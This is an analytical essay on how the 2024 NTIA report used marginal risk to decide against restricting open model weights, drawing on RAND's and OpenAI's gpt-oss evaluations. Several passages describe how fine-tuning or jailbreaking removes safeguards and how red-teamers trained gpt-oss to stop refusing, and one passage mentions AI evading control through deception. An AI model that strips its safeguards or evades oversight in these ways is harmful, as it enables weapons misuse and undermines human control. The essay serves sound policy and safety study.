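# How the 2024 NTIA report used marginal risk to decide against restricting open model weights

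## Why the Commerce Department was asked about open model weights

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US Commerce Department agency that advises the President on telecommunications and information policy, published a report on artificial intelligence models that anyone can download. President Joe Biden had ordered the report nine months earlier. The question was whether the federal government should stop developers from publishing their most capable models, or limit how they do it.

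NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) recommends that the government not restrict the release of open model weights for now, but monitor the risks and keep the option of restricting some future models. The agency judged that the evidence available in mid-2024 was too thin either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

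An AI model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output. Developers set the weights through training, in which a program runs the model on an enormous number of examples and gradually adjusts the weights so that the outputs better meet the developer's objective. People in the field usually give a model's size as its number of parameters, which here means its number of weights. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 140 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary external drive.

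The developer of a closed model keeps that file private. Users reach the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and receive answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file. By 2024, Meta, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and several non-profit groups had done this, though not always with their most advanced models. The NTIA named three consequences of publication and based much of its later reasoning on them.

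When a model's weights are public, other people can alter the model. They can fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of new examples, such as text in a language the developer neglected. Some alterations need no new data. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, pruning removes some of them, and merging combines several models into one. All of this takes far less money, skill and computing power than training a model from scratch, and NTIA expected the gap to widen. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. If a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, someone who has the weights can train it to stop refusing and share the altered version. Users of closed models can get around safeguards too, with cleverly worded prompts ("jailbreaks") or by fine-tuning through an API. But the company can still screen the data those users submit and mix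 safety examples into the fine-tuning, and neither defence works reliably once the weights are public.

A company that has released its weights also cannot withdraw them or control what people do with them. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take the file down, but anyone who already has a copy can share it by other means. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central host. A government restriction on weights therefore has little effect unless it applies before release.

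Finally, people who hold the weights can run the model on their own machines or on rented ones, without the developer seeing how they use it. This lets a hospital use an open-weight model on patient records without sending them to an AI company, but it gives the same privacy to someone planning a cyberattack. The NTIA noted, however, that very large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, so legal tools such as takedown requests may work better on them than on small ones.

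Releasing a model's weights does not make it "open source" in the traditional software sense. Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral student at Princeton, explained the difference at a public event in December 2023 held by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group. According to CDT's rough transcript, *Launch of NTIA's Public Consultation Process* (2024), he said an open-source model would also come with its training code and training data, under a licence without restrictions on use. The government had singled out the weights for study. Elizabeth Seger, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, said at the same event that the weights alone are enough to create the risks people worry about, while many of the benefits require the other components as well.

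A developer can also choose something between fully open and fully closed release, such as giving weights only to vetted researchers (a form of structured access) or releasing a model in stages and watching for problems before widening access. The NTIA therefore treated openness as a spectrum, though the formal subject of its report was weights that the public can download.

### What the executive order asked for

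President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. President Donald Trump had revoked it by the end of January 2025, when the Federal Register (2025) published the successor order. Section 4.6 of Biden's order covers widely available model weights. It opens by stating that innovation can gain a great deal when developers publish weights, but that security can suffer badly, for instance because people can strip out a model's safeguards.

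Biden then gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to hold a public consultation and send the President a report with policy recommendations. The Secretary had to act through the head of the NTIA and consult the Secretary of State. The consultation had to cover the risks of people fine-tuning these models or removing their safeguards, the benefits to research, including safety research, and the voluntary, regulatory and international mechanisms that might manage those risks and benefits. Section 4.6 gave the NTIA no power to restrict anything, so its report could only advise.

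The models in question were "dual-use foundation models", a term the drafters of the order defined with some care. Such a model has learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision (it learns from the data itself, without human labels). It has at least tens of billions of parameters and applies across a wide range of contexts. And it performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health and safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so. The order gives three examples of how a model might pose such a risk:

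- it substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
- it enables powerful offensive cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in many kinds of target;
- it evades human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

Two details of the wording matter for open weights. The phrase about easy modification covers a model that is harmless when released but that inexpensive fine-tuning would make dangerous. The definition also covers models whose developers have added technical safeguards against the unsafe uses, so a company could not take its model out of scope by training it to refuse unsafe requests.

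The number of models that met the definition in 2024 is not entirely clear. Travis Hall, the NTIA official who oversaw the work, told an audience in Washington that some existing models met it, but not many, and that these were the most advanced ones, according to the transcript in *Surveying the Future of U.S. Open Foundation Model Policy* (2024) from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank. Read strictly, the definition depends on dangerous performance, which is hard to establish, but in practice the agency seems to have relied on size. It said that Mixtral 8x7B and the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 met the definition, though it had not first shown that either was dangerous in the required way, and it interpreted "tens of billions" of parameters as a cut-off at 10 billion.

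The NTIA acknowledged that a model's size was already a poor guide to what it could do. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, fell below the size cutoff but outperformed Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks. Many image and video generators also had fewer than 10 billion parameters, including those people were using to make sexual images of real people without consent. Some biological design tools, which help scientists work with proteins or DNA, had only hundreds of millions. The agency discussed several such models even though they fell outside its formal remit, and it listed their exclusion among the limitations of its work.

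The report examines two of the three dangers in the definition and gives very little attention to the third, that a model could evade human control. In an endnote, the agency called this risk "as-yet speculative", reasoning that AI agents of the time could not carry out complex or open-ended tasks on their own. It added that open weights complicate the matter, since people can remove safeguards and run a model with more permissions than its developer intended, but it considered the subject too immature to discuss in depth.

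### The consultation

The NTIA opened its public engagement at the CDT event on 13 December 2023. Alan Davidson, the Assistant Secretary of Commerce who ran the agency, told the audience that the choice between open and closed was not binary. The Federal Register published the formal Request for Comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), on 26 February 2024. The public had thirty days, until 27 March, to answer nine questions, most of which had several sub-questions.

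Some of the questions were definitional. Should weights count as "widely available" once 10,000 entities have them, or a million, or only after open publication? Others asked for forecasts, such as how long it takes for an open-weight model to match a closed one after the closed one appears. The agency asked whether anyone could regain control of weights that had already leaked or gone public, at what cost and how reliably. It also asked whether the amount of computation used in training would hold up as a long-term measure of risk. (Elsewhere in the order Biden had set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations, above which developers had to report on their models to the government. That rule applied to open and closed models alike.)

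From the start, NTIA asked commenters to compare the risks of publishing weights with those of keeping them private, and with those of other software and sources of information. The risk that open weights add beyond what already exists is called marginal risk. On 21 March, six days before comments closed, Davidson (2024), in *Risks and Benefits of Open Foundation Models*, listed the importance of marginal risk among the things the agency had already learned. The comments then reinforced this view. In the notes to *AI Model Weights*, a web version of the report's background chapter, NTIA quotes Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla, the US Chamber of Commerce and many others in favour of the approach. Several of these had a commercial interest in open release, but NTIA also quotes supporters beyond the companies that stood to gain, such as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on biological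 threats.

The NTIA (2024) announced on 5 April that it had received 332 written comments. It also counted two public events as part of the process but didn't name them. They were probably the December session at CDT and the March session at CSIS, where Davidson and Hall spoke. The 270 days ran out on 26 July. That day, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) that the report was ready and would soon appear. The NTIA published it on 30 July.

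### What was at stake in 2024

By then, people disagreed sharply about open models. At the December event, Davidson recalled that a prominent venture capitalist had recently argued against releasing them by saying that nobody open-sources the Manhattan Project. A panellist countered that in the 1990s people had said open-source code was insecure and helped competitors, and the US government had treated encryption code like a munition. A generation later, the panellist said, most websites ran on the open-source system Linux, and open browsers had ended Microsoft's dominance of the web.

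Seger agreed that the analogy captured the benefits of openness but doubted that it applied to safety. When someone finds a bug in open-source software, the community can patch it. Flaws in an AI model may be just as easy to find and exploit but much harder to fix, so openness might favour attackers more than it did in software, though she was not sure by how much. She also agreed that current models added little to what a person could find with a search engine, but said that many people who worried about open release were worried about later models. Seven months later, the NTIA took a very similar position on current and later models.

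National security officials also worried that open weights could undermine US restrictions on selling China the advanced chips used to train large models. Gregory Allen, who moderated the CSIS panel, asked whether publishing weights might give China in software what the government was refusing to sell it as hardware. The opposing concern was competition. If only a few companies controlled the strongest models, smaller firms, universities and non-profits would have to build on those companies' terms.

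Two developments made the report's timing awkward. On 23 July 2024, a week before the report came out, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which was far above the order's size threshold and which Meta presented as a match for the best closed models. Federal restrictions on weights would have affected Meta's releases first. Meanwhile, the California legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols, including the ability to shut a model down. Opponents argued that the bill would discourage open release because developers cannot be responsible for what others do to copies they no longer control. At the end of July the bill's outcome was still uncertain, and both sides were looking for support. Later amendments limited the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled,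 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

The NTIA's press release was more favorable to open models than its report. The agency titled the release "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation", and its opening sentence described the recommendations as embracing openness while calling for active monitoring of risks (NTIA, 2024). The release omits the report's statement that models were changing too fast for the agency to conclude whether open weights, overall, posed more marginal risks than benefits.

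## The three comparisons in the report's definition of marginal risk

The NTIA defined marginal risk twice, and the two versions do not quite match. In the shorter one, marginal risks and benefits are those that public weights add compared with closed models "or from other technologies more generally". Just below it, the agency listed three conditions that a risk or benefit has to meet:

1. Its size differs between dual-use foundation models with widely available weights and such models without widely available weights. Anything that arises equally from both does not count.
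2. It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for non-AI technologies and for AI models outside the executive order's definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
3. It arises from models whose weights will become widely available in the future, over and above models whose weights are already public.

The closed-model condition (number 1) isolates the effect of publishing the weights. If a model writes equally persuasive phishing emails on a company's website and on a stranger's laptop, with the same consequences, the analysis excludes that risk because it comes from AI in general. The other-technology condition (number 2) excludes risks from what people could already do with a search engine or a small model. Oddly, this condition ignores openness, because the agency compared both open and closed dual-use foundation models with everything else. The future-release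 condition (number 3) excludes risks from what people can already do with weights they have downloaded.

The agency took this approach mainly to avoid rules for open models that were "unduly stricter" than the rules for other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It also considered only harms that policy could plausibly affect. This explains the future-release condition, since a restriction does little about weights that are already public.

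The shorter version uses the word "or", so a risk seems to count if it exceeds the risk from closed models or the risk from other technologies. But the NTIA went on to discuss risks "that satisfy all three conditions", which is much more demanding because a risk must then exceed every baseline. The agency did not comment on the discrepancy. The three conditions should probably take precedence, because the agency introduced them as the basis for its policy recommendations.

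NTIA did soften the conditions in one respect, writing that the future-release condition is most relevant to policies that restrict the availability of weights. Officials could perhaps ignore it when designing an audit requirement, but not when deciding whether to stop developers from publishing weights, which was the decision the President had asked about. For that decision, the agency considered it important whether future models would present "substantially greater" marginal risks or benefits than existing open ones, though it gave no figure for "substantially".

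This condition also requires a forecast. Researchers mostly study released models, so their results describe the baseline but provide little evidence about what the next model will add.

### What the NTIA took from Kapoor and colleagues

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) works out the idea of marginal risk in more detail than the agency did. The paper is dated 27 February 2024, one day after the NTIA published its Request for Comment, in which it had already asked for comparisons of this kind, so the agency cannot have got the idea from the finished paper alone. But the NTIA's report cites the paper and quotes several comments that use very similar language.

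They defined marginal risk as the amount that open models add, through "intentional misuse", to the risk society already faces from closed models or from older technologies such as search engines. To estimate it, they adapted a method from computer security called threat modelling, which has six steps here:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
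2. Establish how much risk already exists without open models. Criminals sent phishing emails long before language models, for example.
3. Establish what defences already exist without open models, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk beyond this.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the new risk, perhaps with the help of open models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

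Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it does not show on its own that open models have made society less safe.

The NTIA kept the two baselines, closed models and older technologies, and its shorter definition still joins them with "or". It dropped the steps on defences as separate requirements, so an analyst applying the three conditions could allow for spam filters when estimating the size of a risk, but would not have to. The agency also added a comparison with smaller AI models and applied the same conditions to benefits. Kapoor and colleagues had discussed benefits separately and warned that their framework could not settle release decisions because it had no way to weigh benefits against risks. The NTIA's conditions also lack a way to weigh them.

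The future-release condition differs most from the paper. The paper's second and third steps describe a world without open models. Compared with that world, open image generators pose a considerable marginal risk, because people fine-tune them to make sexual images of real people without consent. Under the NTIA's condition, a new generator that was no better at this than the ones already public would add no marginal risk, however much abuse the existing ones had caused. The paper allows for other baselines, including hypothetical ones, but does not propose the NTIA's.

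The agency also widened the definition by dropping the words "intentional misuse". Many harms involve no malice, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes two. Someone who fine-tunes an open model on harmless data can accidentally weaken its safeguards. A flaw in a popular open model also spreads to the applications people build on it, and the model's developer cannot make them install a fix. The NTIA's definition could cover both harms, which the narrower one excludes.

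The narrower definition also excludes a model that escapes human control on its own. Kapoor and colleagues set aside AI takeover in a footnote as speculative, and they acknowledged that their framework cannot account for risks nobody has thought of yet. The NTIA's wording could cover loss of control, but the agency also set it aside as speculative. Tse and colleagues leave it out because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. Under this marginal-risk argument, a danger can be extremely serious and still fall outside the analysis if closed models pose it equally.

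### Who supported the approach

In an endnote, the NTIA quotes 17 of the 332 comments in support of a marginal analysis. The organisations that submitted them wanted different things. Meta asked for comparisons with older technologies and with closed models. GitHub, which hosts software code, wanted the baseline to include books and internet searches, and concluded that the evidence of marginal risk did not justify restrictions. Databricks, a data and AI company, thought the benefits of even the most advanced open models substantially outweighed their marginal risks. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group wanted federal agencies to carry out marginal risk assessments, fund research on them and use them when buying technology.

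The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also endorsed the approach, citing Kapoor and colleagues, but warned that a developer's decision to leave a dangerous capability out of an open model is "far from final". It pointed to Evo, an open model of DNA sequences. Less than a month after Evo's release, someone had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans.

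This support was broad, but not all of it was independent. People at Meta, GitHub and CDT were among the 25 who wrote the Kapoor paper, and all three organisations filed comments. The commenters also agreed on less than it might appear. CDT wanted a comparison with smaller models that would be harder to control, which resembles the NTIA's addition. But in the quoted passages, no commenter clearly proposed open models that are already public as a separate baseline. Microsoft came closest with "existing systems", which could include them. Support for marginal risk in general is therefore weak evidence of support for the future-release condition, which matters most for restrictions.

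### How the baseline changes the answer

An example with invented numbers shows how strongly marginal risk depends on the baseline. Suppose researchers give a dangerous planning task to several groups of 100 people with no relevant training and let each group use different tools.

| Tools available | People who complete the task | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines and small AI models | 10 | 20 |
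| The best closed model, with its safeguards on | 25 | 5 |
| The best open-weight model already public | 30 | 0 |
| A new open-weight model, not yet released | 30 | – |

The new model has a large marginal risk compared with search engines, a small one compared with the closed model and none compared with the existing open model. The risk counts as marginal under the NTIA's shorter wording because the new model poses more risk than either baseline named there, but it does not count under the three conditions because the new model adds no risk beyond that of the open model people can already download.

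A model's marginal risk can also change while the model stays the same. If the existing open model had never come out, the new one would add 5 to the highest remaining baseline, so its marginal risk depends on which company published first. If the closed model's developer improves its safeguards and that group's result falls from 25 to 15, the gap between the new model and the closed one grows from 5 to 15. The number of people who complete a task is only part of the risk, which also depends on how many people would seriously try it, what else they would need and who might stop them.

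*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists human performance, the models available in some earlier year and a company's own previous model as other possible baselines. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) reduce the choice to a "pre-AI" baseline without modern AI systems and a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. In the example, these would be roughly 10 and 30. Alaga and Chen reviewed AI companies' safety policies and found that the companies were inconsistent in specifying which baseline they used.

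### A real case: OpenAI's gpt-oss models

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI first asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, High means that a model gives novices enough uplift (extra ability compared with working without it) to create known biological threats. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, which is nearly the NTIA's future-release condition applied only to biology.

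In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch but could train it further. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They then made one version as good as they could at biology, using specialist data and a web browser, and trained another on 264 hacking puzzles.

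For biology, they compared the result with three open models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 only once, by a single point, on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that written instructions tend to omit. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but not by much:

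- on tacit knowledge it was comparable to Kimi K2;
- at finding errors in published laboratory protocols it was slightly better than DeepSeek's model;
- on long-form questions about creating biological threats, the difference from all three was within the noise;
- at troubleshooting experiments that do not appear online, it was ahead of all three by a statistically significant margin.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the altered model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with browsing. Sources give slightly different figures for the tacit-knowledge test, but the gap between gpt-oss-120b and OpenAI's closed model is tiny either way. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts gpt-oss-120b 1.2 percentage points lower, perhaps because the figure comes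 from another version.

Training on hacking puzzles helped gpt-oss very little. Every version scored below o3 overall, and no model succeeded in the more realistic simulated networks without hints. The study compared gpt-oss's hacking ability only with o3's, so it did not test whether gpt-oss exceeded other open models.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier, and that the model stayed below the High capability threshold. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

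The comparison may not be fully reliable, because OpenAI was assessing its own product and most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. The researchers also acknowledge that they underestimated what an attacker could get from rival open models, because they did not give those models the same malicious training. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was.

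Another bias probably works in the opposite direction. The biology comparison used a version of o3 without its usual refusals, as an upper bound on what an attacker could extract from the public version with clever prompts. Real attackers would have to get past o3's safeguards and might well get less. The scores would then understate the risk that an open gpt-oss adds relative to a closed o3. The effect of those safeguards is a large part of what the NTIA's closed-model condition is meant to capture. The study also had no group of novices using only a search engine, so it did not directly test the other-technology condition.

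Still, OpenAI measured marginal risk before release, which the NTIA had said existing research could not do. OpenAI was able to do this because it had the weights. A government agency would need the developer's cooperation, or the legal power to demand access.

### Whether small increases add up

Judging each model against the ones already public can let many small increases in risk add up to a large one. In the invented test, people with the best open model complete the task 30 times in 100. Suppose each new open model raises that number by 3, and the government restricts only models that add at least 5. After ten releases the number is 60, but the government has restricted none of them because each release raised the baseline for the next. With a fixed limit of 45, the government would have stopped the sixth release, which would have raised the number to 48.

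Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, since a series of open releases could raise risk to a dangerous level without any clear jump.

An international panel of experts has also warned twice that small increases in risk can compound into a large one, even when each looks acceptable. The panel's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported a "high-level consensus" that marginal risk was the right way to evaluate openness. But it warned of this "boiling frog" scenario, and said that companies or regulators must first decide how much risk is tolerable and keep that limit stable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which cited the NTIA's report, repeated the warning but supported marginal risk less strongly, describing it as "one approach" and a complex one in practice.

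There is a reasonable case for the NTIA's condition. By the time an official decides on a model, the earlier releases have already happened, so blocking this one would prevent only an increase of 3. Defences may also improve in the meantime. The 2025 panel noted that a more resilient society could keep marginal risk low even as models become more capable, in which case the total need not climb as in the example.

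But governments usually make rules for many models at once, and a rule that is reasonable for each release can be a bad one for the series. The NTIA's wording could allow for this, since it refers to restricting "a specific future set" of models. The increase is 3 if that set means the next release, but it could be 30, which is clearly substantial, if the set means everything that developers will publish over the next few years. The objection depends largely on how large a set the agency had in mind, which it did not say.

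The calculation leaves out small benefits in the same way. Ten releases that each slightly improve how well models handle a neglected language may matter a great deal together, though no single one adds much. The condition favours publication in practice, even though it treats risks and benefits alike on paper, because developers are free to publish unless the government finds a reason to stop them.

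The problem also extends beyond open models. GovAI says some companies' safety frameworks allow them to reduce their own precautions if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones, though it considers marginal risk a sensible measure in general. If several companies do this, each can use another's release as its baseline.

Tse and colleagues try to combine the two kinds of test. They recommend the most intensive checks for open models that surpass the best closed ones, standard checks for those that match them, and lighter checks for those well below. These categories move as closed models improve, so a model that gets the lighter checks in 2026 could be far more capable than one that would have had the most intensive checks in 2024. But the framework also has "red lines", outcomes so harmful that a developer should suspend release if its model crosses one, whatever its rivals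 have done. It advises developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed what they can safely release.

### Whether the conditions rule out unsafe releases

The NTIA anticipated part of this objection. It wrote that using marginal risk "does not mean that it is wise to distribute an unsafe open model" just because equally unsafe systems already exist, and that the risks of both open and closed models should be managed.

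That is the right answer, but the conditions do not guarantee it. Suppose that a rate of 30 people in 100 completing the dangerous task is already far too high. The new open model in the table also scores 30, so it adds no risk beyond that of models already public and fails the future-release condition. An official who applied the three conditions strictly would find no marginal risk, and therefore no case for restriction, even while agreeing that the model was unsafe. Blocking it would require a limit on total risk, which the definition does not include.

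The post *marginal risk is bs*, on the forum LessWrong, complains that the concept "justifies unacceptable risk-taking". An example from the discussion there, which is about AI developers in general, shows how this can happen. In it, three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one causes a disaster is 99.2%, and if one developer stops, it is still 96%. Each developer can honestly say that its work adds only about 3 percentage points, even though disaster is almost certain.

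The agency could have answered the objection by regulating open and closed models together, as its remark about managing both suggests. Some of its recommendations, such as those on audits, do cover closed models. But it had made policies aimed specifically at open weights the "touchstone" of its analysis, and the future-release condition applies fully to those policies. The missing limit would have to come from the risk thresholds that the NTIA wanted the government to develop. In July 2024, the agency offered only a sample template for these thresholds and noted that it was not meant to suggest specific ones.

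## What the report found when it applied the test to each danger

The NTIA found clear evidence of added risk for only one of the six dangers in the table below: the production of sexual images of children, and of adults who have not consented.

| Danger | What the NTIA compared open models with | Verdict in July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Internet searches and closed models | No uplift over the internet so far; difference from closed models unclear |
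| Cyberattacks | Free hacking tools and closed models | Unclear, with phishing the likeliest area for a near-term increase |
| Use by rival states | Closed models and the states' own research | Unknown |
| Abusive sexual images | Closed models and older image tools | Open models already add risk |
| Political deepfakes | Closed models | Perhaps no substantial increase yet |
| Disinformation | Closed models and existing propaganda | Experts disagree |

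These comparisons leave out the future-release condition in the agency's own definition of marginal risk. The NTIA predicted that several of the risks would grow as open models improved, but it did not estimate for any of them how much risk a future open model would add beyond that of models already public, as the condition requires. In the chapter on societal risks, it returned to the definition from Kapoor and colleagues, which refers to "intentional misuse", although the chapter also covers chatbots that invent facts and models that discriminate, neither of which requires bad intentions. In the web version of its analysis, *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the agency conceded that marginal risk would be extremely difficult to quantify even with a perfect forecast of model performance.

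### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

The agency worried that people who could not get dangerous information about CBRN weapons from a closed model might get it from an open one, or from an altered copy shared by someone else.

The NTIA then gave two different accounts of how much this added. On access, it wrote that the difference between what open models, closed models and search engines could tell people "remains unclear". A few paragraphs later it stated flatly, "No current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift on these tasks" relative to public information on the internet. *Public Safety*, the web version of the chapter, repeats the second statement without hedging.

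Endnote 49 to that sentence cites no supporting study. It gives only a "counterpoint", AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The agency did not elaborate, but elsewhere it distinguished between language models, which mostly pass on existing information, and biological design tools, which can create new information. AlphaFold can predict the shape of a protein nobody has examined, which a search engine cannot do. The sentence therefore seems to be about language models, although its wording covers every kind of model.

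The most likely basis for it is an experiment by RAND, an American research organisation, which the NTIA cited in several nearby notes. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked teams of researchers to play attackers and plan a biological attack. They wrote four scenarios, involving a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region and a private military company. Three teams of three people worked on each scenario. One team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two large language models (LLMs) from summer 2023, identified only as LLM A and LLM B. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours.

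Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues combined the biological and operational scores by taking their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which limits how much a clever operation can make up for a useless pathogen.

| Teams | Average score | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
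| Internet only | 3.52 | – | – |
| Internet and LLM A | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and LLM B | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Both LLM groups together | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). The experts did not consider any of the plans good enough to base an effective attack on.

With only twelve teams, though, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.45 points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8. The results are therefore compatible with LLMs making the plans worse or raising the average score by more than a fifth.

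Mouton and colleagues thought that the people in each team mattered more than the model. They had added three teams with LLM access to one scenario. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or LLMs, and they finished last and third from last of all 15 teams. The third, made up of people skilled at jailbreaking, came first with a score of 5.24. But only four experts scored its plan, and the plan did not go through the group discussion that lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. The researchers attributed the team's success in biology to careful reading of academic papers rather than to the model.

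The LLMs in RAND's study may have helped so little partly because of safeguards that an open model would lose. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to search engines. The NTIA's notes cite researchers who removed the safeguards from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model, for less than $200. Safeguards are probably not the whole explanation, since LLM B was more willing to discuss an attack and its teams scored slightly lower than LLM A's. Some of those teams said they had to spend time checking LLM B's answers.

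The experiment also did not compare open models with closed ones. It tested only the other-technology condition, and only for planning, since it involved no laboratory work. Mouton and colleagues said they had not measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker, and advised continued monitoring. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article on the limitations of such studies, Walsh (2024) quoted a broader conclusion that accompanied the study, that LLMs "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. The NTIA's statement was broader still, covering all current models and extending to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which RAND had not studied.

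In March 2024 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security warned the agency about gaps in this research. In its *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the center accepted that several small studies had found no statistically significant advantage over search engines. But it pointed out that none had tested a model deliberately trained on relevant material, such as virology papers, or an LLM used with a biological design tool. It also knew of no published evaluation of what design tools such as Evo could contribute to a weapon on their own.

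The Center read the existing results less optimistically, too. In a study by OpenAI, experts with access to GPT-4 scored higher than those without it on all five measures of accuracy, though not by a statistically significant margin. The Center also expected practical skill to become less of an obstacle as more laboratories offered automated experiments that customers could run remotely. It wanted the government to plan for a reasonable probability that open models would meaningfully help people trying to make biological weapons.

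The NTIA accepted some of this. It warned that models trained on specialised CBRN data, or much better at multi-step reasoning, might pose a risk, and it called for separate research on each type of weapon. It also noted that making a pathogen takes equipment and expertise as well as information. Yet its flat statement made no exception for untested combinations.

### What happened to the claim of no uplift

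By 2025, other researchers at RAND disagreed with the 2024 conclusion. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) used a series of examples to argue that models could already guide "motivated users" through developing biological weapons. They did not think better tests of models would necessarily be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

AI companies were also becoming less confident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is weaker than finding that the models did help, but very different from finding that they didn't.

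The most direct challenge came in February 2026, when *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) compared novices who could use LLMs with novices who had only the internet, the same baseline as in the NTIA's statement. The participants worked on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Results from experts who used only the internet were available for four of the task sets, and the novices with LLMs beat the experts on three. The models often did better alone than novices did with them, so the novices were probably not getting all the help the models could give.

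These tasks did not require anyone to handle a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which describes a randomised trial of novices doing laboratory work, argues that computer-based tests do not measure the hands-on skill needed to carry out a procedure. The few earlier laboratory studies of this question tended to be short or to have no more than ten participants. Zhang's result is strong evidence that LLMs help novices with the intellectual part of the work, but it does not show how many of those novices could complete the physical part.

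It also doesn't prove that the NTIA was wrong in July 2024, since models improved a great deal in the meantime. But the agency's statement was no longer true of the models available in 2026, at least for biology, so a policy still based on it would be relying on outdated information.

The later studies mostly address the comparison with the internet, which is a separate question from whether publishing the weights increases the risk. The new safeguards on closed models may have changed the answer to the second question, since they widen the gap in risk between a closed model and an equally capable open one. The altered gpt-oss that OpenAI tested in August 2025 came close enough to o3 in biology for that gap to matter.

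### Cyberattacks

The NTIA's baseline for cyberattacks included tools that hackers could already download for free, such as Metasploit, which is used both to break into computer systems and to test their defenses. Less skilled attackers had been gaining access to such tools for years, so the agency thought AI might continue an existing trend rather than change the situation drastically. It expected phishing and other attacks that deceive people to increase the most in the near term. It cited Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had judged in January 2024 that finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities would still depend on human expertise in the near term.

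The evidence about open models was thin. The agency gave one real case, from a news report on findings by the security company CrowdStrike. It wrote in the main text that Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers steal employees' login details, but in an endnote that the model "has already helped" attackers design tools for doing so. The more striking research it cited involved closed models, some of which could hack websites without human guidance.

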